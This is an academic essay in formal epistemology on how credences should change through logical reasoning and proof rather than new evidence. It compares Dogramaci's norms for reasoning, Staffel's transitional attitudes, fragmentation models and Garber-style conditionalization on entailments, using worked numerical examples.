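The agent described earlier, who has not computed the 53rd decimal place of π, gives each digit credence 1/10 by what philosophers call direct inference, which Dogramaci regards as a quick but fallible rule of thumb. If she now asks for the first time whether the digit is prime, three applications of R2-a take her from credence 1/10 in each of 2, 3, 5 and 7 to credence 4/10 that it is prime. She has gained a new credence without new evidence. If she then calculates the digit and finds that it is 2, R1 permits her to replace her credence of 1/10 in 2 with certainty. R1 also permits her to become certain that the digit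 is prime and that it isn't 3, because she can prove both.

The order in which she revises her credences matters. If she becomes certain that the digit is 2 but leaves her credence in 3 at 1/10, adding the two gives credence 1.1 that the digit is 2 or 3. Dogramaci can reply that R2-a applies only to rational credences, and that the proof has already made the 1/10 irrational. But then she has to know which of her old credences the proof has undermined before she can apply the rule.

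Dogramaci wants such reasoning to be infallible in the way valid arguments are, so that it never leads from truth to falsehood. Credences are not straightforwardly true or false, so he links them to beliefs that are. In his view, it is correct to say that someone has credence 1/10 in p exactly when it is correct to say that she believes the chance of p is 1/10. By "chance" he means evidential chance, which is relative to a body of evidence. Suppose a fair coin toss has already determined whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. The physical chance of heads on the next toss is then 0 or 1, but the evidential chance is 1/2 for someone who did not see the first toss.

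Staffel rejects any such link, because a person can have a definite degree of confidence in p while being unsure what the probability of p is, in any sense of "probability". The rules do not depend on who is right, since Dogramaci offers another way to identify the reasoning he means. It is reasoning in which someone who loses all her justification for the conclusion must also lose some of her justification for what she based it on.

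However, if evidential chances obey the axioms, the chance that the digit of π was a 2 was already 1 before she calculated anything. The link then has the odd consequence that she falsely believed the chance was 1/10. Dogramaci can accept this, because he holds that a fallible rule can produce a rational but false belief.

Another rule, R3, permits someone with credence x in p, and conditional credence y in q given p, to adopt credence xy in "p and q". To show that untrained people can follow it, Dogramaci imagines a student who learns that half the cars on a road are red and that a sixth of the red cars are BMWs. She can work out that a twelfth of the cars are red BMWs. She would get the same answer if she were told that a quarter of the cars are BMWs and a third of those are red. Comparing the two calculations brings her close to discovering Bayes' theorem.

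### When a permission becomes a requirement

If every rule of reasoning only permitted inferences, a student who follows a proof and still doubts its conclusion would be doing nothing wrong. Dogramaci avoids this result with two ideas from Harman. The first is that we should not clutter our minds with useless inferences, such as going from the belief that birds fly to the belief that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. The second is that an interest in a question can turn a permission into a requirement. If someone is interested in p, or ought to be, and p is a simple or recognized consequence of what she knows, then she must believe p.

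David Christensen, who defends omniscience as an ideal, used the case of Kelly, who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but does not conclude that she is in danger. Kelly is clearly irrational, and Christensen argued that eliminating all such mistakes leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience. Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake differently. He says that she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger but need not be interested in Fermat's Last Theorem. He replies similarly to Christensen's comparison with ideal chess, arguing that a thinker can leave most questions alone, unlike a chess player, who has to move at every turn.

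Dogramaci turns these ideas into norms for changing credences. Here, someone counts as "considering" a proposition if she does consider it or ought to.

| Norm | What the agent is considering | What she is in a position to know | What she must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-1 | p, and evidence that puts her in a position to know p | p | Adopt credence 1 in p on the basis of that evidence |
| HD-3 | p and q | They are not both true | Make her credence in "p or q" equal the sum of her credences in p and q |
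| HD-Entailment | p and q, with less credence in q than in p | It is not the case that p is true and q false | Raise her credence in q or lower her credence in p, until q has at least as much as p |
| HD-Partition | A set of propositions | Exactly one of them is true | Make her credences in them add up to 1 |

In the last three she must also make the change on the basis of the knowledge in the third column.

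Hacking proposed norms that apply only to what the agent knows. Dogramaci's norms apply to what the agent is in a position to know, since otherwise she could escape a requirement by refusing to believe something obvious. He doesn't analyze the phrase "in a position to know", but assumes that it covers simple deductive steps and excludes remote consequences for which the agent has no proof. A mathematician who was deeply interested in Fermat's Last Theorem in 1980 therefore didn't violate these norms by being uncertain of it.

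None of the norms, not even HD-Entailment, is stated in terms of entailment or necessity. HD-Entailment only requires that the agent be able to know that p is not true while q is false. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, must have credences in the butler's guilt and the maid's guilt that add up to 1, even though no law of logic limits the suspects to two.

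An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the interest condition. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Dogramaci allows that each judgment might be rational on its own, as the result of a quick rule of thumb. But the experimenters asked for a ranking, so their subjects had to consider the two propositions together, and from then on it was irrational to keep the higher credence in the conjunction.

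This account fits much of what mathematicians do. Two consequences of a mathematician's beliefs can conflict for years without her being irrational, but she must deal with the conflict once she considers them together. On Dogramaci's view, she can also forget a proof and stay confident of the theorem, because a rational thinker has to remember only her conclusions.

### Which credence should move

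HD-Entailment requires an agent to raise one credence or lower another, but does not specify which. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924 that, if the axiom of choice is true, one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Suppose that a student has credence 0.7 in the axiom and 0.05 in the doubling of the ball, and then follows the proof. Any of these responses satisfies the norm:

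| Response | Credence in the axiom | Credence in the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the consequence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Doubt the axiom | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Meet in between | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Become more confident of the consequence than of the axiom | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Dogramaci admits the gap and compares it with a familiar one about ordinary belief. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" may infer q by modus ponens or, if she has better reason to reject q, infer not-p by modus tollens. Logic rules out only the combination of p, "if p then q" and not-q. Dogramaci says that the inference she should make depends on where the strength of her evidence lies, but that he does not know how to make that metaphor precise. R2-a and R2-b compete in the same way. Suppose someone knows that Smith and Jones cannot both get a job, and has credence 1/3 that Smith will get it, 1/3 that Jones will, and 1/2 that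 one of them will. R2-a permits her to raise the 1/2 to 2/3. R2-b permits her to lower the two credences of 1/3 until they add up to 1/2, but does not specify how to divide the reduction between them.

Dogramaci points out that the question does not arise for Bayesians, who have only one rule for revising credences. In the student's case, that rule gives a surprising answer. Suppose she treats the proof as ruling out the case where the axiom is true and the doubling is impossible, then rescales her remaining credences. Since her credence that the axiom is true and the doubling is possible can't exceed 0.05, at least 0.65 of her 0.70 credence in the axiom lies in the case she eliminates. Her new credence in the axiom is at most 0.05/0.35, or 1/7. Most mathematicians reacted to the theorem by accepting that the doubling is possible, reasoning that the pieces are so irregular that they have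 no volume. A student who conditionalized on "the axiom entails the doubling" could do the same, but only if, in her earlier credences, that entailment already counted in favour of the doubling.

So Dogramaci's silence here may be more reasonable than a definite rule that depends on credences the student had no good reason to hold. But he still leaves open a question that matters a great deal to mathematicians, who often have to decide whether a strange consequence counts against an assumption.

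The norms give even less guidance in the Mercury case. HD-Entailment applies only when the agent has less credence in q than in p. Einstein was already certain of Mercury's advance and far from certain of his theory, so the norm did not apply to him. HD-1 requires him to become certain that the theory entails the advance, but none of Dogramaci's norms then requires him to become more confident of the theory. Dogramaci keeps conditionalization for empirical evidence, so he could borrow Garber's rule to require that increase, but he would then be treating the entailment as evidence.

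### Updating while still incoherent

People keep receiving ordinary evidence while they wait for proofs. An astronomer who has not yet noticed what her theory entails may have incoherent credences when she gets a new set of observations. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) points out that conditionalization is not defined for such a person. If she has credence 0.4 in "H and E" and only 0.3 in E, because she has stated them in ways that hide their connection, the usual formula divides the first by the second and gives 4/3, which is above the maximum of 1.

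De Bona and Staffel extend Lewis's betting argument that a coherent agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from a sure loss. An incoherent agent may already face a sure loss, so telling her to avoid one doesn't help. De Bona and Staffel instead tell her to avoid any updating plan that would increase her sure loss. For an agent who starts out coherent, and so faces no sure loss, this is equivalent to the standard advice.

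The argument concerns new evidence, and it doesn't help much in choosing among the student's four responses. Before she revises, a bookmaker who knows the proof can sell her a dollar ticket on the axiom for 70 cents and buy one on the doubling from her for 5 cents, so that she loses at least 65 cents. Each of the four responses in the table prevents this, so avoiding a sure loss gives her a reason to change something but no reason to keep the axiom rather than abandon it.

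*Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel's earlier book on degrees of rationality, separates these matters. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, one chapter deals with people who reason from irrational starting points and distinguishes three types of change in credence. One type involves neither new information nor new attitudes. The student's revision is of this type if she already had credences in both the axiom and the doubling, and if following the proof does not count as gaining information.

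### Credences in the middle of an inquiry

Dogramaci's R1 applies once someone has a proof, so it does not cover the logic student who has checked only two of the four rows in the truth table for Peirce's law. Staffel (2025), in *Unfinished business*, develops a theory of such intermediate states. She argues that while we are deliberating we hold transitional attitudes towards the possible answers to our question, which differ in kind from the terminal attitudes we form when we reach a conclusion. Her examples of complex deliberation include weighing someone's guilt in court and searching for a mathematical proof.

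A credence can be either a conclusion or a provisional estimate. Suppose the student, after two rows, has credence 0.8 that the formula is a tautology. If someone makes her bet then, 0.8 may be her conclusion about how likely it is, given everything she has to go on. If she is pausing before the third row, 0.8 is a provisional estimate, and she has not yet settled what her information supports. Staffel at first held that credences and suspended judgment could be transitional but beliefs could not, and she returned to the question of beliefs in a 2025 article.

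Transitional attitudes have their own standard of rationality, which she calls pro tem ("for the time being"). In the summaries of her work on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, she explains that they need a separate standard because the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification, on which Dogramaci relies, works well for conclusions but badly for the attitudes people hold while still reasoning. The student's information about Peirce's law already supports certainty, because the formula and the definitions of its symbols settle the matter. Measured against that support, the student's 0.8 is a mistake, but jumping to certainty after two rows would be a worse one.

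Staffel applies her theory to logical learning in the chapter "Bayesian Double Standards – How to Model Logical Learning". One natural way to use the distinction is to require terminal credences to be coherent and hold transitional ones to a weaker standard. The student's credence of 0.8 would then not violate any norm that applied to it, and her move to 1 would complete a single piece of reasoning. An updating rule would have no earlier settled opinion to revise.

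This fits the truth-table example better than the Mercury example. In November 1915 Einstein was asking what his equations implied about Mercury's orbit, and his estimates during the calculation were plausibly transitional. But he also had an opinion about the theory itself, which he had worked on for years. If that opinion was a conclusion, it was a terminal attitude, and the calculation changed it. If we call it transitional because he was still investigating gravitation, then hardly any scientist's credence in a live theory is terminal, and a coherence norm for terminal credences applies to little.

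Staffel can draw this distinction and still apply conditionalization to logical learning. She and De Bona have defended superconditionalization for agents who learn logical as well as empirical claims, which suggests that she considers a theory of deliberation compatible with a rule for updating on what people learn by deliberating.

### Knowledge in separate compartments

On another explanation, someone who learns without new evidence already had the information, in a part of her mind that she wasn't using. Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, describes Julie, who has just painted a square room with sides of 9 feet. She knows how to find the area of a square and that 9 × 9 is 81, but in the carpet shop she realizes that she doesn't know how much carpet to buy. Schwarz's chess player was in a similar position, since he knew every fact that made his move a blunder.

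Fleisher models such people as having several fragments, each with its own credences and background knowledge. Different fragments guide a person in different tasks. In the shop, Julie is using a fragment that does not give her access to what she knows about areas. On this picture, a discovery can consist in applying information from one fragment to a task guided by another.

He then applies the model to old evidence. When Einstein evaluates general relativity, he opens a fragment for that task and leaves Mercury's orbit out of its background knowledge. In the fragment he uses for teaching astronomy, he remains certain of the orbit. Suppose that in the evaluating fragment his credence in the theory is 0.2, and his credence in the orbit is 1 given that the theory is true and 0.1 given that it is false. Conditionalizing on the orbit within that fragment raises his credence in the theory to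 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

The arithmetic is the same as for an ur-prior, but Fleisher locates those credences in an actual part of the scientist's mind, or at least in a model of how the scientist evaluates a theory. He recognizes the problem that, by choosing a convenient fragment, we could show that almost anything is evidence for anything. He considers requiring all of a person's fragments to share a single ur-prior and differ only in their background knowledge. A looser constraint would let the ur-priors differ slightly.

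The model has a serious limitation as a theory of logical learning. Fleisher represents each of a person's fragments by a probability function over the same set of propositions, so every fragment is certain of every logical truth about those propositions. If general relativity entails Mercury's orbit, then the orbit has probability 1 given the theory in every fragment that gives the theory any credence, including those Einstein had before he did the calculation. The model can explain why the orbit supports the theory, but not why Einstein had to calculate to find that out.

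Julie's case raises the same difficulty. A fragment that contains the length of the sides already contains the area, because every possible room that is 9 feet square has an area of 81 square feet. To explain her ignorance, we must suppose that the shop fragment lacks the measurements, or that she fails to access a contingent fact, such as what "9 × 9" refers to. That may be right about Julie, who already has the information and needs only a reminder. It is a less natural account of Lagrange's theorem, since before anyone proved it, nobody had the answer in any part of their mind.

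Fragments could still help the rule-based approach. Dogramaci finds a similar theory by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo sensible, and thinks a full account should combine it with his own. His norms apply to what an agent is considering, and fragments would explain why she can fail to consider something she knows.

### Is a finished proof new evidence?

Many Bayesians would reject the idea that these changes are non-evidential. Pettigrew holds that we learn logical facts and should update on them as we do on other evidence. By completing her truth table, the student learns that all four rows come out true. If her tutor had told her this, everybody would call it evidence, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it is evidence just because she worked it out herself. Dogramaci's HD-1 even uses the word, requiring the agent to become certain of p on the basis of "evidence" that puts her in a position to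 know it.

This reply works well for proofs and calculations that end in a definite result, but it is less convincing when applied to every step along the way. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts p and accepts that if p then q, but will not accept q until Achilles adds the premise that if both are true, q must be true. Once Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for another. A reasoner who could change her credences only by conditionalizing on the logical fact that justified each change would face the same regress. After learning that fact, she would still have to work out her new credence, which in Garber's example means dividing 0.3 by 0.4. If she had to conditionalize on the result of the division before she could use it, she would never finish.

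Some changes of credence must therefore come from following a rule without first learning, as evidence, that the rule is correct. On a related point, Dogramaci doubts that conditionalization is one of our basic rules, because people need other reasoning to see why they should obey it, much as the student with the red BMWs can derive Bayes' theorem from fractions of fractions.

Pettigrew can accept this. He already distinguishes between ruling out worlds and setting credences in response, and people could do both by reasoning with basic rules. His norm would then apply to the resulting credences, and Dogramaci's rules to the reasoning that produced them. Each kind of norm rules out some mistakes that the other permits. Dogramaci would call it irrational to let a coin toss change one's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, since the toss gives no reason for the change, but superconditionalization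 can permit a plan to do so. Dogramaci's rules, however, don't cover plans, so an agent who plans to raise her credence whatever she discovers already violates superconditionalization but has not yet broken any of his rules.

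## One discovery worked through under each rule

Suppose an agent is considering a hypothesis H and a statement E that nobody has yet checked. She has these credences:

| | E true | E false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| H false | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

She treats H and E as independent, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Then she proves that H entails E. Under every rule, she must lower her credence in "H is true and E is false" from 0.2 to 0. The rules differ in how she should redistribute that 0.2, and so in her new credences in H and E. The last column gives her new credence in H if she was certain of E before she found the proof.

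| Rule | H | E | H, with E already certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out "H and not-E" and rescale | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| Superconditionalization, with credences only in H and E | 0 to 0.4 | 0.833 down to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Conditionalize on "H entails E" (one possible prior) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.571 |
| Repair the ur-prior by moving the 0.2 to "H and E" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.571 |
| Norms for reasoning | may stay at 0.4 | may stay at 0.5 | may stay at 0.4 |

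### Striking out a case never helps the hypothesis

If the agent strikes out the forbidden case, she has 0.8 left and divides each remaining credence by 0.8. "H and E" goes from 0.2 to 0.25, and each of the two cases where H is false goes from 0.3 to 0.375. Her credence in H falls by 0.15 and her credence in E rises by 0.125.

H can never gain from this step, whatever the numbers. Let h be the old credence in H and b the old credence in "H and not-E", with b below 1. Then

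new Cr(H) = (h − b) / (1 − b),

and the loss is

h − (h − b)/(1 − b) = b(1 − h) / (1 − b).

The loss is never negative, because none of b, 1 − h and 1 − b is negative. It is 0 only if the agent gave the forbidden case no credence to begin with or was already certain of H. In the example it is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15. Her credence in H can never rise, because H is true in every possibility she rules out. E is false in all of those possibilities, so her credence in E can never fall.

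### An agent with credences only in H and E

Pettigrew allows an agent to have credences in H and E but none in their combinations. Suppose she has credence 0.4 in H and 0.5 in E, and let a be the weight on the world where both are true. The weights on the other worlds follow:

- H true, E false: 0.4 − a
- H false, E true: 0.5 − a
- both false: 0.1 + a

No weight can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.4. When she strikes out the world where H is true and E is false, the remaining weights add up to 0.6 + a, which gives

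new Cr(H) = a / (0.6 + a) and new Cr(E) = 0.5 / (0.6 + a).

If a is 0, she ends with credence 0 in H and 0.833 in E. If a is 0.2, as in the original table, she ends with 0.25 and 0.625. If a is 0.4, she keeps 0.4 and 0.5. The step removes no world where H is false and no world where E is true, so her credences in not-H and in E stay in the ratio 6 to 5. This means she can't choose her new credences in H and E separately.

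At one end of the range, an agent's weights already excluded H and E both being true, so the proof refutes H. At the other end, her weights already excluded H being true without E, so she learns nothing from the proof. We cannot tell which case she is in from her credences in H and E alone.

### Keeping both credences

Dogramaci's norms require the agent to become certain that H and not-E are not both true. His norm for entailments requires a further change only if her credence in E is lower than her credence in H. Her credence is 0.5 in E and 0.4 in H, so she may keep both.

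But if she also considers the four combinations of H and E, keeping both figures forces her to change other credences. "H and E" must now account for all of her 0.4 in H, which leaves 0.1 for "E without H" and 0.5 for neither, compared with 0.3 each before. Her credence in E on the supposition that H is false has dropped from 0.5 to 1/6, though a proof about what follows from H gives her no reason to change that credence.

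Dogramaci's norms do not require her to keep both figures, and his rules of reasoning allow two ways to change them. She can add her credences of 0.2 in "H and E" and 0 in "H and not-E", and lower her credence in H to 0.2. Or she can keep H at 0.4 and raise "H and E" to match it. If she lowers H, her credences in the four combinations add up to only 0.8. She must then assign the missing 0.2, and the norms do not specify where. Dividing it among the combinations in proportion to their current credences gives the same result as striking out and rescaling, while adding it all to "H and E" gives the repaired ur-prior.

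### Conditionalizing on the entailment

To apply Garber's rule, the agent needs prior credences in the combinations of H, E and X, where X is the proposition that H entails E. His condition (K\*) requires her to give zero credence to "X is true, H is true and E is false". Otherwise she can divide her credence as she likes. Each prior below agrees with her original credences in the four combinations of H and E.

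| Prior | X, H and E | X and E, not H | X, neither H nor E | Total for X | New H | New E | New H, with E already certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.571 |
| Favourable | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.889 |
| Unfavourable | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.182 |
| Bare conditional | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.4 |

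On the independent prior, she thinks H is equally likely whether or not it entails E. When she learns X, she keeps her credence of 0.4 in H, all of it now in "H and E", and the other two cases get 0.3 each. Repairing her ur-prior by moving the forbidden 0.2 to "H and E" gives the same credences. The two methods agree whenever X is independent of H and, given that H is false, also independent of E. This does not conflict with Wagner's result about approaches of Garber's type, because that result concerns hypotheses that bear on a whole family of pieces of evidence.

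On the bare-conditional prior, X is true in every case except the forbidden one, where H is true and E is false. The agent therefore treats "H entails E" as meaning only that the forbidden case does not hold, and conditionalizing on it is the same as striking out that case and rescaling the rest.

Although the four priors give very different answers, (K\*) does limit what the discovery can do for H. X and H can be true together only if E is true as well, so

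new Cr(H) ≤ Cr(H & E) / Cr(X) = 0.2 / Cr(X).

Learning X can therefore raise her credence in H above 0.4 only if her prior credence in X was below 0.5, her credence in E given H. If her prior credence in X was 0.6, her credence in H would have to fall to 1/3 or less. This follows from her earlier credences. Given H, her credence in E was only 0.5, so her credence in X could be at most 0.5. For her overall credence in X to be 0.6, she must have thought X more likely if H is false than if H is true.

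The limit matters most when the consequence is hard to believe. Suppose she had credence 0.01 in "H and E" and 0.39 in "H and not-E", and still had credence 0.4 in X. On Garber's rule, her credence in H falls from 0.4 to at most 0.025. If she instead repairs her ur-prior by moving the 0.39 to "H and E", she keeps 0.4 in H, and her credence in E becomes at least 0.4, though she had thought E almost incredible. The repair is reasonable if she doubted E only because she had not worked out what H implies, but not if she had good independent grounds for the doubt.

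### When the evidence is already known

Now suppose the agent learned E before she found the proof. Conditionalizing on E leaves her credence in H at 0.4, because she regarded H and E as independent. By the time she finds the proof, she already gives no credence to "H and not-E", so ruling it out changes nothing. Superconditionalization, which allowed a range of answers before, now allows only one, as long as she distinguishes no more than the four worlds. The weights must be 0.4 on "H and E" and 0.6 on "E without H", so her credence in H stays at 0.4. Dogramaci's norms require no change either.

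On the independent prior, by contrast, the proof raises her credence in H to 0.16/0.28, or 0.571. As with Sprenger's imagined scientist, taking E into account has made X and H positively correlated. Her credence in X is now 0.8 given H and 0.4 given not-H, so learning X doubles her odds on H, from 2:3 to 4:3. In Garber's formula, s is 0.4, r is now 0.56 and ε is 0.096, so her new credence is 0.4 + 0.096/0.56.

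The repaired ur-prior gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), which is again 0.571. Howson's classical calculation gives the same figure if the agent starts with a credence of 0.4 in H and assigns E a probability of 1 given H and 0.5 given not-H. All three calculations leave the prior for H unchanged and make E more probable given H than given not-H.

The agent could also have found the proof first and observed E afterwards. If she strikes out and rescales, her credence in H falls from 0.4 to 0.25 when she finds the proof, then returns to 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 when she observes E. She ends up as confident in H as when she started, even though she has derived a prediction from it and seen that prediction come true. On the independent prior, her credence stays at 0.4 after the proof and rises to 0.571 after the observation.

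Garber's rule does not guarantee this increase. On the unfavourable prior, the proof lowers her credence in H to 0.182, even though she knows E is true. Someone who wants the answer 0.571 has to justify starting with the independent prior, and Kinney found that kind of justification lacking in later solutions of this type.

### What a proof adds to the bare conditional

The rules disagree partly because they represent the discovery differently. Striking out the case where H is true and E is false represents it only as the conditional "if H then E". Garber represents it as the stronger claim that E follows from H. He used this difference to explain how someone can be certain that "if A then B" is true without being certain that A entails B, which requires the conditional to be valid.

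A simple example shows that the difference can matter. Suppose a quizmaster chooses one of two computer programs at random, with probability 0.4 for the first, and runs it. Let H be "the first program was chosen" and E be "the output is an even number". The agent can read both programs but hasn't worked out what either does, so she gives an even output credence 0.5 for each program. These are the credences in the original table. She then traces the first program and proves that it prints an even number.

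Her credence in H should stay at 0.4, since reading a program gives her no evidence about which one the quizmaster chose. Her credence in E should rise to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If she had already seen an even number come out, the proof should raise her credence in H to 0.571. Repairing the ur-prior gives these answers, and so does Garber's rule if she treats the content of the program as independent of the choice. Striking out and rescaling wrongly gives 0.25 for H, or 0.4 if she had already seen the even number.

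Suppose instead that she leaves the programs unread and asks an assistant, who has seen everything, whether the first program was chosen and printed an odd number. The assistant truthfully answers no. Her credence in H should then be 0.25, because the answer rules out one of the ways the first program could have been chosen. In both versions she starts with the same four credences and becomes certain of the same bare conditional. Since her credence in H should be 0.4 after the proof but 0.25 after the assistant's answer, the conditional can't be all she learned from the proof.

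Yablo's coin cases do not cover this discovery, even though the bare conditional is equivalent to a disjunction, "H is false or E is true". On his view, how an agent learns a disjunction can affect her new credences. If she learns this one by discovering that H is false, her credence in H falls to 0. If she learns it by seeing that E is true, her credence stays at 0.4. If a sign announces only the disjunction, Yablo agrees with ordinary conditionalization, and she ends at 0.25. When she traces the program, she discovers a connection between H and E without seeing that H is false or that E is true. Yablo's account of disjunctions has no separate place for such a connection, because he holds that a disjunction is made true only by whatever makes one of its halves true.

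Striking out and rescaling is nevertheless right for some proofs. Suppose an agent is solving a sudoku, a number puzzle with exactly one solution, and has narrowed the solution down to ten completed grids, which she thinks equally likely. Let H be "the top left digit is 7" and E "the centre digit is 3". Two of the grids have both digits, two have only the 7, three have only the 3, and three have neither. She then proves from the clues that a 7 in the top left forces a 3 in the centre, which eliminates the two grids with only the 7. If she has no reason to treat the other eight differently, her credence in H should be 2/8 = 0.25 and her credence in E 5/8 = 0.625.

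Garber's rule gives the same result if she understands how entailment works in a sudoku. The clues determine every digit. If the top left digit is not a 7, then putting a 7 there contradicts the clues, and a contradiction entails everything, including a 3 in the centre. So, given the clues, "H entails E" is false only when H is true and E is false. She should therefore have the bare-conditional prior.

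The same holds for any hypothesis H of pure mathematics, if "H entails E" means that no mathematically possible case makes H true and E false. Such a hypothesis is true in every possible case or in none, so the entailment is no stronger than the conditional. Every hypothesis entails a known theorem in this sense, so learning that a conjecture does is no reason to trust it more. If mathematicians are impressed when a conjecture leads to a known theorem, they must be responding to something more specific, such as a short derivation that needs the conjecture. By contrast, "the first program was chosen" and general relativity could each have been true or false whatever the mathematics, so what they entail is a separate question from whether they are true.

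Pettigrew's framework can represent this difference, but Dogramaci's norms apply as soon as the agent is in a position to know the bare conditional. They therefore place the same constraints on her credences in H and E whether she reads the program or hears from the assistant.

### Should a rule fix the new credence?

The rules also differ in how much they leave open. Garber preferred conditionalization, which gives each agent a unique answer, to Good's rule, but that answer depends on her prior, and her choice of prior is left open. Two agents with the same credences in all four combinations of H and E can learn the same entailment and end up at 0.8 and 0.1, and neither is mistaken by Garber's standard.

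Superconditionalization still leaves some freedom in how the agent updates. If her worlds distinguish whether H entails E but she has no credence in the entailment, her old credences are compatible with the weights of any of the four priors, and with any new credences in H and E that give E at least as much as H. The earlier limit of 0.4 on H no longer applies, because it depended on representing the discovery as the bare conditional.

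Her plans must still be consistent with each other. Suppose she plans to move her credence in H to 0.8 if she finds that H entails E, as on the favourable prior. With the same weights, she must then plan to move it to 0.32/0.9, or about 0.356, if she finds that H does not entail E.

In the program example, a rule that merely permits the right answer seems too weak. Someone who knows how the quizmaster chooses, sees an even number and traces the first program should have credence 0.571 that the quizmaster chose it. If she keeps 0.4, she has overlooked something, though she violates none of Dogramaci's stated norms. But the example has a definite answer only because the chance is known to be 0.4 and there is good reason to treat the program's content as independent of the choice. Einstein had nothing comparable for general relativity, so if a rule gave him an exact figure, the precision would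 come from credences he had supplied himself.

Dogramaci does not claim that his list of norms is complete. In reply to a question from Declan Smithies, he writes that a complete set of norms for reasoning would require people to reason in fairly specific ways, not just to reach attitudes that fit together. His model is a norm for outright belief. Someone who believes p, can know that q follows from it, and has no reason to disbelieve q must infer q, as long as she is considering both and rationally keeps her belief in p.

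A similar norm for credences could apply to an agent who was unsure of E, given H, only because she had not worked out what H implies. It would require her to keep her credence in H and move her credence in "H and not E" to "H and E", which gives 0.4 and 0.7 in the program example. It would not apply to someone with independent grounds for doubting E. To state the norm fully, Dogramaci would need to explain when such grounds are strong enough to defeat the inference, and he says he does not know how to do this even for outright belief.

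## Testimony, mistaken proofs and certainty

The agent in the worked example correctly proved for herself that H entails E. A rule for logical learning should also cover people who are only told a result, as Hilbert was, and people whose proofs are mistaken.

### Being told a theorem

Suppose a logic student has credence 0.6 that a certain formula is a tautology. Call this proposition T. She asks her tutor, who she thinks would say yes with probability 0.95 if T is true and 0.1 if it is false. Let S be "the tutor says that T". Then

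Cr(T | S) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.57/0.61 ≈ 0.93.

S is an ordinary fact about what somebody said, so she can conditionalize on it in the usual way. She only needs a framework that includes possibilities in which T is false, such as Garber's enlarged language or Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. If a second, equally reliable tutor works independently and also says yes, her credence rises to about 0.99, but it stays at 0.93 if he only repeats what the first tutor told him.

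If the formula is a tautology, a logically omniscient agent is already certain of T, so she can learn only about the tutor from his answer. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be guessing or to know the subject, in which case he answers correctly 95% of the time. When he says yes, her credence that he knows the subject rises from 0.5 to 0.95/1.45, or about 0.66. A student who has the same doubts about him but credence 0.6 in T has to judge the tutor and the formula together. After he says yes, her credence is 0.54 that he knows the subject and 0.80 in T.

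The same method works when an expert reports an entailment. In the worked example, an agent with the independent prior who already knew E raised her credence in H from 0.4 to 0.571 when she proved that H entails E. If she instead hears of the entailment from a colleague as reliable as the first tutor, her credence in H rises to 0.54. This assumes that the colleague's report depends only on whether the entailment holds, not on whether H is true.

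### What a proof adds

Pettigrew treats proof and testimony alike because both rule out worlds, and he allows that a tutor's word can make a student certain of a tautology.

There is also a case for treating proof and testimony differently. Mathematicians expect a published proof to give readers the author's own reasons for believing the theorem, so that they need not take the author's word for it. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two such cubes, and the same holds for every higher power. Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too small to contain. Longworth (2015, *In the Margins*) gives this as the most famous apparent example of mathematical testimony, although Fermat wrote the note for himself. Later readers could treat the note as some evidence for the theorem, but it contained no steps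 for them to examine.

If someone announces a counterexample to a theorem, a reader who has the proof can look for the faulty step, while a person who has only heard the result from an expert must weigh the counterexample against the expert's reputation. Learning that the expert often jokes about such results should also lower the hearer's confidence more than the reader's. Someone who proves a theorem usually learns more than the theorem itself, since she may see that the argument also works under weaker assumptions.

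On Dogramaci's view, a person can rationally believe a theorem because someone she trusts took the small steps to it, even if she could not reproduce any of them. But one version of R1, his rule for becoming certain of something, requires her to grasp the proof. Under that version, a person who trusts an expert may be very confident of the theorem but may not use R1 to become certain of it.

In practice, it is hard to separate proving a fact from being told it. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually cites results she has never checked, so she relies on her colleagues' testimony. By the last page of a long proof, she also relies on her memory of having verified the first page, which amounts to testimony from her earlier self.

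### Why certainty is risky

Conditionalizing on a proved theorem T raises its credence to 1, and no later conditionalization can lower it. For any proposition D with credence above 0,

Cr(not-T & D) ≤ Cr(not-T) = 0, so Cr(T | D) = 1.

If D contradicts T, D has credence 0 and Cr(T | D) is undefined. The same is true in Pettigrew's framework, because learning only shrinks the set of personally possible worlds.

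Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but, as Dogramaci notes, it contained an error. Wiles repaired it the following year with his former student Richard Taylor. Anyone who had conditionalized on the theorem in 1993 would have remained certain of it after hearing about the error. She would have been right about the theorem, but until the repair her certainty would have rested on an argument she knew was faulty.

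In 1913, a slip led Einstein to calculate that his preliminary theory gave 1,821 seconds of arc, when it actually gave 18. If he had become certain of the false result, his credence that the theory gave 18 would have been 0. After correcting the slip, he would have had to conditionalize on a proposition with credence 0, for which the rule is undefined.

### Trusting a proof at 0.95

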